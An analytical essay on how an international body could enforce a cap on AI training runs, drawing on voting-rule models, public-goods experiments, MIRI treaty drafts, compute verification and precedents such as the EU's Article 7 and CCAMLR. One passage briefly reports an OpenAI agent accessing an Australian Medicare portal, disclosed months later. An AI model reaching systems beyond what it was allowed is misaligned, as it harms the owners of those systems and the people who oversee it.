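For example, suppose a body has five members, and an action gives each of them a benefit of 1 at a cost of either 0.5 or 1.6, with equal probability and independently of the others' costs. A supporter gains 0.5 from the action and an opponent loses 0.6. With three supporters, the group gains 0.3 overall (1.5 for the supporters minus 1.2 for the opponents). With two, it would lose 0.8. A majority of three is therefore the best rule if members obey it. It gives each member an average of 0.078 a round, five times as much as unanimity, under which the group acts only once in 32 rounds on average. But an outvoted member has to accept a loss of 0.6 now to preserve 0.078 a round in future, which it will do only if δ is at least about 0.88. If members are less patient than that, they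 won't comply when outvoted, and unanimity is the best rule that works.

A compromise such as four votes out of five makes matters worse. An outvoted member still has to give up 0.6, but the organisation acts less often and so is worth less to that member, which raises the threshold to 0.91. Maggi and Morelli prove that, in their model, the best workable rule is always either the ideal majority or full unanimity.

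In the model, similar preferences among members favour majority voting over unanimity. Members who often agree gain more from the organisation, so they have more to lose by wrecking it. If all five members shared the same view in half of the rounds, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.88 to about 0.79. High stakes have the opposite effect, because they increase what an outvoted member has to give up. When members are moderately patient, the best arrangement is majority voting on technical questions and unanimity on sensitive ones, which is roughly what the European Union does.

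Payments to outvoted members also make majority voting easier to sustain, provided members are paid after they have acted, since otherwise they could take the money and still refuse to act. But a supporter may pretend to be opposed in order to be paid, and the majority may not pay. If members are impatient enough, majority voting cannot be sustained even with payments.

Maggi and Morelli illustrate the model with real organisations but do not test it statistically. The model fits the European Union and the International Standards Organization, which both moved from unanimity towards majority voting, and they find it hard to think of a body that moved the other way. In the model, this shift happens because new members can make an organisation more valuable, which makes members more willing to accept losing a vote. Organisations may also change their rules for other reasons, for instance because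 unanimity is slow with more members.

### How far the argument applies to an AI cap

The premise that nobody can force a government to comply seems safe for the countries that train the largest models, but the premise that supporters will comply is much weaker. Maggi and Morelli assume that an action fails unless everyone takes part, so a supporter that cheats loses its own benefit. In a variant of the model, an action can succeed without full participation, but countries that stay out get nothing, as Britain arguably got nothing from the euro when it kept the pound.

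If A breaks a cap on training runs, by contrast, it still benefits from the restraint of B, C, D and E. In the repeated game above, all five members prefer 3 a round to 1 and would gladly vote for the cap, but each would earn 5 by breaking it. Maggi and Morelli deliberately leave out this temptation and acknowledge that it would create a further cooperation problem. Their assumption would be about right if A believed that any breach would cause a disaster that also struck A. But a government that thinks it can manage the risk has a reason to cheat even on a rule it voted for.

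In the model, members vote on an action and carry it out in the same round, so they have no time to change their minds. But a cap may last for years, and in that time a new government may take office or A's developers may find a much better way to use large training runs. A's original vote is then poor evidence of what A wants now.

The model also assumes that members are identical and that none of them knows in advance which side of future votes it will be on. But A, with 45 per cent of the computing power, can predict quite well that a cap will restrict it more often than it restricts D. Maggi and Morelli expect, without working it out in full, that a member that can manage well alone is harder to punish. The best rule might then give vetoes only to strong members. This is a reasonable argument for letting A block new rules that it would never obey, but it is uncomfortable to give the veto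 to the member that can do the most damage by breaking the cap.

None of this justifies a veto over penalties. The members in the model never vote on punishment, since cooperation ends when someone disobeys. Maggi and Morelli also treat enforcement separately when they classify the World Trade Organization as a unanimity body. They mean its rule-making, not its system for settling disputes, which enforces rules that members have already accepted. An AI body could stay consistent with their argument by requiring unanimity to adopt a cap while denying an accused member any vote on its own breach.

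They also admit that a threat to end cooperation permanently is hard to believe, because after a breach everyone would want to start again. They suggest expulsion as a more credible alternative, with each remaining member cutting its links with the offender and continuing to work with the rest. Losing one of many identical members does the others little harm. But if the AI body expelled A, 45 per cent of the members' computing power would no longer be under the cap.

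### Costs, shallow promises and credible threats

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock introduced the trade-off between the difficulty of reaching a decision and the harm of being outvoted. According to Maggi and Morelli, Buchanan and Tullock favour unanimity because no other rule ensures that a group acts only when nobody ends up worse off.

That property suits a rule for building a road or raising a tariff, but it is a problem in a rule for penalties, because a penalty is supposed to leave its target worse off. Buchanan and Tullock also distinguish the choice of a voting rule from the decisions members later make under it. People can agree unanimously to let a smaller majority decide later, if each expects to gain from the arrangement over time. All five members, including A, could therefore agree at the founding that any three of the other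 four may suspend a violator. A might accept this to protect itself against a breach by B, but it would have much less reason to accept after breaking the cap itself.

States may comply with a treaty without any threat of punishment because it requires little more than they would have done anyway. For this reason, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance can be misleading. When a treaty requires more, states are more tempted to break it, so it needs stronger enforcement.

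In the repeated game, a shallow commitment is one where T is no larger than R. If the cap is higher than anything A plans to train, A gains nothing by breaking it, and A's veto over punishment does no harm. But if A can veto every punishment and the others never respond separately, only such caps will hold. The body could then report perfect compliance without having changed anyone's behaviour. Shallow commitments may still be worth having if they get members used to reporting their training runs, or if members can later lower the cap. The Antarctic record gives some hope that they can, since states there have found it easier to revise existing measures than to adopt new ones.

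A deeper commitment needs a punishment that the punishers will still want to carry out after a breach. This requirement is central to the economist Scott Barrett's analysis of environmental treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Ending cooperation for good does not meet the requirement if it leaves both A and B with 1 a round, because B could have 3 by forgiving A.

A penance can solve this problem. Suppose A must keep the cap for one round while the others exceed it, earning 0 while they earn 5, and cooperation then resumes. B benefits from this punishment, so it has good reason to insist on it. A gains 2 from its breach and loses 3 one round later, so the threat deters A if δ is at least 0.67. After a breach, A will accept the penance if δ is at least 0.33, provided that refusing would bring one round of mutual punishment and then the same demand again.

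The credible threat requires more patience than the original one (0.67 instead of 0.5). It would also be reckless in an AI treaty if B had to train above the cap to carry it out. A could instead give the other members money, or computing time within the cap, in return for readmission. The punishers would still gain from the penance, which is its useful feature.

### Laboratory groups that had to agree

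Requiring more votes for a punishment protects both innocent and guilty members. Suppose, for example, that A has no vote, and that each of the other four members independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting punishment for a guilty member and a 20 per cent chance of supporting it for an innocent one.

| Votes needed, out of four | Chance of punishing a guilty member | Chance of punishing an innocent member |
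|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 18% |
| 3 | 94.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 0.2% |

With these invented numbers, moving from three votes to four reduces deterrence a lot and adds very little protection. Real groups may behave differently, and economists and sociologists have studied them with public-goods games. Each player receives 20 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. Each point in the pot returns 0.4 points to every member of the group, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each point while the group as a whole gains. Players then see what the others gave and can spend points to reduce one another's earnings.

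van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues (2014), in *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, had 184 students in Utrecht play in groups of four. A punishment took 6 points from the target and cost each punisher 2. In some sessions any player could punish alone, in others at least two of the three remaining players had to want it, and in others all three did. The target never had a vote. What the researchers call unanimity is therefore close to consensus minus one, but stricter, because a player who did nothing blocked the punishment.

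Without punishment, contributions began at around half of the 20 points and fell almost to zero over ten rounds. Van Miltenburg and colleagues estimate that individual punishment raised contributions by 13.9 points, the majority rule by 10.2 and unanimity by 5.9. Their statistical model adjusts for the many players who gave nothing or everything, so these figures are not simple differences between averages. Players were about equally likely to propose a punishment under each rule, but far fewer proposals passed when more players had to agree. When someone wanted to punish a player, no punishment followed in 81 per cent of cases in the unanimity sessions, compared with 58 per cent in the majority sessions.

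About a quarter of proposed punishments were misdirected, aimed at players who had given at least as much as the average of the others. The unanimity rule stopped 98 per cent of these, but the majority rule stopped 91 per cent, so the extra vote mostly protected people who had given little. The experiment also tested rewards, and groups that needed unanimity failed to agree on them in 97 per cent of cases. Contributions in these groups were not measurably higher than in the game without rewards or punishments.

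The ranking of the rules is less certain than it appears from these figures. When the researchers compared whole sessions, only the difference between individual and unanimous punishment was statistically significant. None of the differences remained significant under their most cautious correction for players in the same session influencing one another.

In an earlier experiment, players contributed more when punishment required collective support. *Cooperation under alternative punishment institutions* (Casari and Luini, 2009) studied 240 students in Siena, who played in groups of five. Under the "consensual" rule, a punishment took effect if at least two of the other four players requested it, and again the target had no vote. Players contributed an average of 8.46 of their 20 tokens under this rule, compared with 4.46 when anyone could punish alone. Letting players see how much others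 had already punished someone made almost no difference (4.38). The two-vote rule blocked fewer than one in ten requests to punish players who gave nothing, but more than seven in ten against those who gave over 15 tokens. However, two of the four sessions account for most of the improvement.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that contributions under their majority rule were very similar to those under Casari and Luini's two-vote rule. The results differ mainly because individual punishment worked much better in Utrecht than in Siena, where more players used it against generous contributors. Requiring a second vote is therefore most useful when group members often punish the wrong people. Members of an AI body might well do so, since rivals have reasons to accuse one another falsely and the evidence will often be unclear, but neither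 experiment is evidence that the body would need everyone's vote to punish.

Neither experiment tested the veto that worries the founders of an AI body, because the targets of punishment had no vote. With a veto, a target who cared about money would probably have refused to lose points, and the group would have been back in the game without punishment, where contributions collapsed.

Other features of the experiments make them only a rough guide to how governments would behave. In Utrecht the players were anonymous, could not talk and changed groups after every round. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that repeated meetings and discussion could help a group to agree on punishments. But their players paid nothing for proposals that failed, whereas a government that proposes to punish a powerful member may suffer for it even if the vote fails. The players also did not depend on the target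 for anything, whereas E depends on A for chips.

### Developers who commit only together

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds commitments and sanctions to a model of an AI race. Two developers compete for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. Skipping them multiplies its speed by s, but if it wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. In the model, pr is the probability of disaster when a developer never takes precautions.

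Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when pr is greater than 1 − 1/s, but competition pushes them towards unsafe development until pr exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, the main value in the study, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. The dilemma lies between these limits, where both developers would gain from safety but tend not to choose it. Below 33 per cent, both developers do better in the model if they both take the risk.

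Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment stands only if both agree. A developer that refuses can take risks without penalty. One that commits and then cheats faces a sanction that slows it down. The other developer may impose the sanction, which slows its own progress too, or an outside institution may do so. Han and colleagues simulate a population in which players tend to copy more successful ones, and look at which strategies become common, rather than calculating what far-sighted developers would choose.

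In the dilemma range, the option to commit generally made unsafe development less common than punishment alone did. The most successful strategy in the lower part of this range was to commit, stay safe if the other developer also committed, punish it if it cheated, and take risks if it refused to commit. A developer therefore couldn't exploit a safe rival by refusing. When risks were low, developers could decline to commit and keep taking risks, whereas punishing all risk-taking held back development that was beneficial in the model. Sanctions from an institution gave similar results. However, when punishing harmed the punisher heavily, some developers that committed and then cheated survived in the population.

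This model is useful for an AI body because everyone must consent at the start but no further consent is needed later, so a member that cheats cannot veto the sanction. If it could, a developer could sign, let its rival slow down, and race ahead without a penalty.

The result is early and theoretical, and it leaves out much of the problem. In the model, a disaster takes away the gains of the developer that caused it and harms no one else. If the technology could injure people around the world, safety would be the better choice across a much wider range of risks. The developers also know whether a rival has cheated, so they need no inspections and no finding of breach. There are only two developers, so neither can be a bystander like E. Han and colleagues expect the basic race to work much the same with more developers, but they leave commitments among larger groups to future work. If five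 developers had to agree before any commitment took effect, a single refusal would leave all five without a commitment.

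## Deciding that a commitment has been broken

The repeated games above assume that every member knows who has cheated. A real body would have to find out, and it could err in either direction. Suppose that after A exceeds the cap, the body finds it in breach with probability q. In any round in which A keeps the cap, the body wrongly finds it in breach with probability f. Either finding brings the permanent punishment described earlier. With the same payoffs, A keeps the cap only if

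δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f).

If the body catches 80 per cent of breaches and never convicts wrongly, the threshold is 0.56. A 10 per cent chance of a wrongful finding raises it to 0.63, which weakens deterrence as much as missing another 20 per cent of breaches would. If that chance is 40 per cent, the threshold reaches 1 and the threat no longer works, because A is too likely to be punished even if it doesn't train the larger model. This happens even though the body is still twice as likely to punish A when A is guilty as when A is innocent.

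A finding also has to convince bystanders such as E, which could otherwise refuse to take part in a penalty. Reaching a finding takes three decisions, which are easily treated as one. Suppose B notices a jump in the electricity use of one of A's data centres. Somebody has to decide whether to investigate. Inspectors then have to establish the facts, for instance that A used three times the permitted computing power. Finally, somebody has to declare whether this was a breach or an exempt use, such as medical research. A needless investigation wastes a visit and may expose some secrets, whereas a wrong declaration can lead to penalties against an innocent member. An investigation should therefore require much less agreement than a declaration.

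### Two drafts, two voting rules

Two drafts from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, differ sharply on who decides whether a commitment has been broken. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dates from September 2025. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of AI training, and set up an executive council. Article III of the September treaty describes a broad council, and Article X gives it the power to order inspections.

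| | September 2025 treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus |
| Declaring a violation | Majority | Consensus |
| Changing the yearly limit on inspections | Majority | Consensus |

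Under both drafts, a council member accused of breaking a commitment keeps its vote. Under the September rules, eight votes are enough for an inspection, so a suspected council member would need seven others to withhold their support to block one. Under the November rules, the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself.

The procedure after approval is nearly identical. The inspected party must grant access within 24 hours of the council's call. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The treaty's technical staff choose the inspectors from lists prepared with the parties, and both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve them. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory.

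These rules also leave a violator some smaller loopholes. The 24 hours begin only when the council has decided, so a slow council gives A as much warning as a slow inspector would. Searching vehicles can stop A from driving its chips away, but not from deleting files. The drafts do not specify whether a party can withdraw its approval of an inspector once it is accused, which would give it another way to delay. Twenty inspections a year, or one every 18 days, may be plenty, but if rivals use them up on weak suspicions by June, A's other sites cannot be challenged until January. Under the November rules, A could also refuse to raise the limit.

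The reasons for the two designs concern politics more than inspection. In its annotations, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the broad council as an illustration of what governments could build if leaders around the world recognised the danger. It concedes that a central agency requires more trust between states, and mentions a US–China arrangement as an alternative in which each side would give up less autonomy. Scher and colleagues chose that alternative, arguing that power over the agreement should reflect who leads in AI and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to consent. They also value consensus because it makes the restrictions hard to loosen under short-term pressure.

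That last argument is a good one for the cap but a poor one for inspections, because a consensus rule keeps the default in place when members disagree. The cap stays if they cannot agree to change it, but a data centre also goes uninspected if they cannot agree to inspect it. Scher and colleagues use a safer default elsewhere in their draft, where a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either side can stop the training by withholding approval, whereas a veto over a challenge inspection protects training from scrutiny.

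### The problem with a council of two

Scher and colleagues propose that, in addition to the council, the United States and China each run an independent verification effort with their own intelligence services, because both would insist on reaching their own conclusions anyway. Each party would promise not to interfere with the others' satellites and other remote sensing, and not to conceal prohibited activity from them. The agreement's technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered.

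The parties to bilateral arms agreements have usually inspected each other, as in 58 of the 61 compliance mechanisms counted in Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*. Thirty American inspectors, for example, lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). The Soviet Union had accepted their presence in the treaty, so the Americans did not need its consent to check each truck.

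National verification could replace much of a blocked investigation, but it cannot produce a joint declaration. If American intelligence concludes that China has broken the agreement, China can veto the council's finding. Excluding the accused from the vote would leave the United States to decide alone, and excluding the accuser as well would leave nobody to vote. If the United States decided alone, other countries would learn nothing from its verdict that they had not already learned from its accusation, and China could use the same method to declare the United States in breach.

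A council needs at least three members for anyone other than the two opponents to take part in the decision. Even then, the third member would have the deciding vote in every dispute and would face heavy pressure from both sides. The November agreement allows the council to expand, but under its consensus rule each new member would also have a veto. Expansion would help only if the founders also changed the rule for findings.

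In practice, each of the two governments would judge for itself, and the agreement allows protective actions on credible evidence without a prior finding. This may be enough if only the United States and China matter. It works much less well if a penalty depends on third countries, such as E in the five-member body. The November agreement guarantees full information to Washington and Beijing, but other parties depend on what those two governments, or the head of the technical body, choose to share. Under the September treaty, an agency that finds a declared training run was illegal must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. The founders of a two-member council could add that duty and forbid either member to veto a factual report.

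### A fishing vessel in two places

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) decides matters of substance by consensus and has no neutral investigator to settle factual disputes. CCAMLR's *Report of the Thirty-Ninth Meeting of the Commission* (2020) records that on 19 January 2020 a New Zealand patrol aircraft found the Russian vessel *Palmer* in an area closed to fishing. The ship's tracking system had placed it nearly 800 nautical miles away. New Zealand concluded that the *Palmer* had falsified its position and proposed adding it to the commission's list of vessels involved in illegal fishing.

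Russia replied that it had inspected the ship in Busan, South Korea, and found no violation. It also claimed that the photographs' metadata showed signs of changes made the day after the flight. Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings* adds that Russia demanded "neutral evidence", which it said an accuser could not supply. China did not endorse the tampering claim but pointed out that the commission had no detailed rules for aerial surveillance.

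The demand for neutral evidence was reasonable in itself, since a government may well doubt photographs taken by its accuser. But Russia controlled much of the evidence that could have cleared the ship. Many members asked it for verifiable tracking data, catch records and the onboard observer's report. Russia said it had supplied verifiable data, while Britain and the European Union said it had not shared what they needed. The commission did not reach consensus, and the *Palmer* stayed off the list.

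At the same meeting, Panama proposed listing one of its own ships, the *Nika*, and the commission agreed. The list worked when the responsible government accepted the charge. Dialogue Earth notes that members resolve most compliance questions in CCAMLR cooperatively, so the veto obstructs enforcement in the minority of cases where a government resists.

The members agreed to form an online group to exchange information on the *Palmer*, but nobody set it up, according to a 2021 paper by New Zealand. ASOC (2022), a coalition of environmental groups, reports that the commission received no official report on the ship at its 2021 meeting. The procedure is also difficult to change, because any member that expects to need its veto can block a rule that would remove it. In 2008, a review panel suggested that the convention's dispute settlement should also cover conservation measures, but the members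 did not adopt the idea.

### Independent experts and minority requests

The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on the public's environmental rights, has a Compliance Committee of independent experts who serve in a personal capacity and consider complaints from the public. In March 2017 the committee found that the European Union gave citizens and environmental groups too little access to its courts. The EU could not stop the committee from reaching this conclusion, but the treaty's parties still had to endorse it. At their meeting that September, the EU was willing only to "take note" of the finding. The parties put off the decision until October 2021, when they endorsed the finding. The EU amended its law the same month.

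Even without endorsement, the independent finding gave critics of the EU an authoritative text to cite. The EU eventually changed the rule, though it is hard to tell how much of the change the finding caused. Four years may be tolerable for a dispute over access to courts, but A could complete many training runs in that time. An AI treaty could avoid the delay by making an expert committee's finding final, or at least valid until the members overturn it.

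The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) can begin an investigation against a member's will, although its 57 participating states normally decide by consensus. Under its Moscow Mechanism, which dates from 1991, one state with the support of nine others can send experts to examine a particularly serious threat to human rights commitments. In 2020, 17 states used the mechanism to investigate Belarus after its disputed presidential election. Belarus refused to cooperate, so the expert worked from abroad, using testimony and documents, and published a report of widespread abuses.

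The report was not an OSCE decision. A joint measure would still have needed consensus, and the OSCE can disregard the accused state's objection only in cases of clear, gross and uncorrected violations. But with the report, governments considering their own response no longer had to rely on a rival's word. A similar rule in the five-member body might let any two members start an investigation, so B and C could start one even if A objected and E kept quiet. The weak point of such an investigation would be access to evidence. In Belarus, victims and witnesses could describe what had happened to them, but the only people who see an illegal training run may be A's own employees.

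### What evidence of an AI breach would look like

A cap on training is easier to judge than a ban on dangerous AI, because a breach is defined by a number. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its top speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take about 23 days to reach the drafts' limit of 10²⁴ operations, and 10,000 chips would take just over two days. Both drafts give an accused party five days to answer a formal question about its conduct, so A could finish the 10,000-chip run before its answer was due. Members can request an inspection without waiting for the answer, but they will often be trying to prove a past breach rather than stop one in progress.

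Some evidence does not depend on A. Chip manufacturers know how many chips they delivered, and satellites can detect a data centre's heat. Both indicate how much training A could have done, but the same chips also run finished models for customers. Inspectors need access to the chips to tell these uses apart, and Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first have to be physically present. A copy of the finished model is also not enough to show how much computing power A used to train it. For an ordinary training run, that amount is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training) multiplied by the number of text fragments the model learned from. An inspector can count the parameters in the copy, but needs A's records to learn how much text A used.

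Treaty commitments about what a model can do, or which research is allowed, would be even harder to judge. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Experts who can tell the difference are expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would therefore compete for staff with the companies it inspects, and might have to recruit their former employees.

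Employees are probably the best source on a secret breach. Both drafts prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers, require parties to offer them asylum, and provide for interviews with researchers. Under Article IX of the September treaty, the international agency would conduct the interviews and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The November agreement gives both tasks to the United States and China, and allows the researcher's home state to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But an engineer is unlikely to describe an illegal training run with an official of her own government in the room.

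A developer's own disclosure may come late. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. The case involved no international commitment or training cap, but the notice came about three months after the event, which is longer than either of the training runs in the example above. The portal's operator could search its own records for traces of the agent, whereas no outsider has such records if a company exceeds a training cap inside its own data centre.

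Formal accusations may also come late, or not at all. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments have historically not requested challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator, though they give no count of such cases. They recommend that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help E, which might welcome an inspection of A but would never dare to request one.

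Founders can reduce their dependence on A's records by making it a breach to withhold them. It is hard to prove how many operations a training run used, but easy to see whether A let inspectors in within 24 hours. The November agreement already has a rule of this kind for declared training runs, under which the technical body may refuse permission if a party does not give the body's staff enough access to the data. For suspected secret runs, however, a party has to admit inspectors only after the council calls for an inspection. If A sits on that council and can veto the call, it can avoid the inspection without ever refusing inspectors, so the other members cannot cite a refusal as a breach.

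## Suspending a member's vote and expelling members

Once a body has found a member in breach, it can punish that member fairly easily by taking away some of its rights. Refusing to count a vote requires no money, no inspectors and no help from the offender. But the available measures differ in how severely they penalize the member and how much influence over it the body keeps.

The mildest step is to bar A from voting on its own breach. This stops A from acquitting itself, but A still votes on the budget, new members and the cap, and all its duties continue. The bar is hardly a penalty, since defendants in domestic courts do not sit on their own juries either.

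Suspending A's vote on all subjects is a harsher penalty, and how much harsher depends on the voting rule. A loses its one vote among five under majority voting, but under consensus it loses a veto over everything the body does, including any lowering of the cap. While suspended, A must still report its training runs, admit inspectors and pay its share of the budget.

The members may also suspend A's other rights, such as its seat at meetings, its eligibility for office or its access to shared research. A's duties again continue, but some of these rights also benefit the other members, who can't question A at meetings if they shut it out.

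Expulsion ends A's membership and normally its duties as well. Unless the founding treaty keeps some of those duties in force, A may then train models of any size and turn inspectors away. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas note in Good Authority's *good to know exiting an international organization* that governments often use "expulsion" and "suspension" interchangeably, and that only a handful of expulsions have been permanent.

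### Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union

The European Union's founding values include democracy, the rule of law and respect for human rights. Under Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the other members can suspend some rights of a state that seriously and persistently breaches these values. National governments make these decisions in the Council, where ministers meet, and the European Council, where presidents and prime ministers meet.

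| Step | Who can propose it | Votes needed | Number of states, with 27 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a clear risk of a serious breach | A third of the states, the European Parliament or the European Commission | Four-fifths of the Council | 21 of 26 |
| Finding a serious and persistent breach | A third of the states or the Commission | Unanimity in the European Council, where abstentions do not block | No objection among 26 |
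| Suspending rights, including the vote | Not specified | 72 per cent of the states, with 65 per cent of their population | 19 of 26 |
| Changing or lifting the suspension | Not specified | The same as for suspension | 19 of 26 |

The last column counts 26 states because Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) excludes the accused state from both the vote and the total. The thresholds for the suspension itself come from ECNL (2025), a legal organisation that supports civil society groups. The first two steps also need the consent of the European Parliament, which requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. The accused state has a right to a hearing before the first finding and can submit observations before the second.

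The treaty requires unanimity for the second step, the finding of a persistent breach, but a government can abstain without blocking it, so the rule is in effect consensus minus one. This is still by far the hardest step. If each of the 26 other governments independently has a 10 per cent chance of opposing a measure and otherwise supports it, the four-fifths vote has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding, but the finding has only a 6 per cent chance. Even if each government's chance of opposing were 2 per cent, the finding would fail in about two cases out of five. Once the finding exists, however, up to seven governments can oppose the suspension without stopping it. Because the drafters set a stricter vote for the finding than for the suspension, an ally of the accused has to contest whether the breach happened.

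A suspended state remains bound by all its obligations, and the Council must consider how the suspension would affect people and companies. The EU treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member.

### Poland and Hungary, 2017 to 2026

EU institutions have opened Article 7 proceedings twice. In December 2017 the Commission proposed a finding against Poland, whose Law and Justice government had brought the courts under closer political control. In September 2018 the Parliament did the same against Hungary under Viktor Orbán, by 448 votes to 197 with 48 abstentions. Hungary argued at the EU's Court of Justice that the abstentions should count as votes cast, which would have reduced support from 69.5 per cent to 64.6 per cent, below the required two-thirds. The court ruled in 2021 that they did not count, so the motion had passed.

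Ministers then held regular hearings at which Hungary's government defended itself. According to Népszava's *Magyar Péter az Európai Parlament elnökével tárgyalt*, the Council never voted on the Hungarian case because fewer than four-fifths of the members were in favour. The Polish case did not reach a finding either.

Hungary and Poland blocked sanctions by promising to veto any against each other. Article 354 excludes only the state whose case is under discussion, so each could vote on the other's case. Even if the other 25 governments had all agreed that Hungary was in breach, Poland alone could have stopped the finding. Neither case reached the European Council, so neither government had to use its veto. The promise probably had its effect earlier, by making the first step seem likely to cause a quarrel without leading to a penalty.

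The promise cannot fully explain the failure, because the first finding needed only 21 of 26 governments, so at least five besides Poland must have been unwilling. Népszava attributes the failure to a lack of will among the other members, some of which may have feared setting a precedent or needed Hungary's consent on other matters.

Poland stopped protecting Hungary after Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, but Slovakia could still block any punishment. Robert Fico, who had become Slovakia's prime minister that autumn, said in January 2024 that he would not agree to punish Hungary. An accused government needs only one ally at a time, and an election in another country can give it a new one. Excluding every state under investigation from all such votes would have stopped Poland and Hungary from protecting each other, but it would not have stopped Slovakia from protecting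 Hungary. It would also give governments a reason to accuse an accused state's ally just to remove that ally's vote.

The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024, after Tusk's government began to restore the independence of the courts. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of 199 seats in April 2026 and ended Orbán's sixteen years in power. The new government had changed more than a hundred laws by November, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*. Centrum.cz's *Magyar mění Maďarsko rychlostí, která překvapila i europoslance* reports that a parliamentary delegation visiting Budapest in October praised the pace of reform but still had concerns about judicial independence, high-level corruption, media ownership and minority rights.

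Closing the case is also slow. In September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (2026) reported that a final decision was likely in early 2027, whereas tportal expected the Parliament to vote in December. The EPP Group, which is the Parliament's largest and includes Magyar's party, argues in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's values. The EPP Group and the right-wing groups that have always opposed the proceedings together have about 384 of the 719 members, but ending the case would take 480 votes if every member voted.

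The remaining votes were still uncertain after a debate on 24 November. Social democrats, Greens and the Left wanted more reforms first. tportal listed the liberals as unconvinced, while ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) quotes the liberal Sophie Wilmès suggesting that the Parliament reconsider the case without writing "a blank cheque". At the end of November 2026 the case was still open, more than eight years after it began.

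Voters removed both governments, and neither state ever lost its vote, so the cases are poor evidence that Article 7 changes behaviour. The proceedings may have damaged the two governments' reputations, but the EU was also withholding money from Hungary, so the effect of Article 7 is hard to isolate. Népszava points out that the release of the money depends on specific conditions, while Article 7 sets none. An AI treaty could state at the outset what A must do to recover its vote, such as deleting the model and opening its training records.

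### Removing a state's rights elsewhere

In January 1992 the members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), now the OSCE, adopted "consensus minus one", which lets them act without a member's consent if it commits clear, gross and uncorrected violations. In July, during the war in Bosnia, they used it to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro. Russia was reluctant but accepted a suspension of about three months, which the members later extended. A government that will not agree to an open-ended penalty may accept one that expires unless all the other members renew it, though this gives that government another veto at each renewal.

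The exception covered only political measures outside the offender's territory. This limit mattered in Yugoslavia, where the CSCE had sent observers to Kosovo and two other regions in 1992. Belgrade would let them stay only if it got its seat back. The other members refused, and the observers had to leave in mid-1993, less than five years before war broke out in Kosovo. A small team might not have prevented the war, but because of the suspension, the CSCE could no longer observe a region it was worried about. Yugoslavia returned in November 2000, after Slobodan Milošević had lost power.

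The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union on 14 December 1939, two weeks after the invasion of Finland. Article 16 of the League's Covenant let the Council expel a member that violated the Covenant if all the other members represented on the Council agreed. Only seven of the 15 Council members voted for expulsion, while others abstained or were absent, so its legality has been disputed since. China abstained because it depended on Soviet arms for its war against Japan, much as E depends on A for chips. Since abstentions did not block the decision, China did not have to choose between voting against its supplier and preventing the expulsion. The expulsion did not help Finland much, as the Soviet Union went on fighting and Finland ceded about a tenth of its territory in March 1940. The expulsion also ended the Soviet government's duties to the League.

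In the United Nations, members backed down from suspending a vote even though the offender could not veto the suspension. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions has no vote in the General Assembly. By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed that limit because it refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo, and France was about to pass it. The International Court of Justice had advised in 1962 that these costs were expenses of the organisation, which members had to share. The United States wanted to apply Article 19, and Soviet officials hinted that they might leave. To avoid deciding who could vote, the Assembly conducted almost its whole 1964–65 session without voting, adopting only what nobody opposed. In August 1965 the United States stopped trying to enforce Article 19 and reserved the right to withhold payments of its own.

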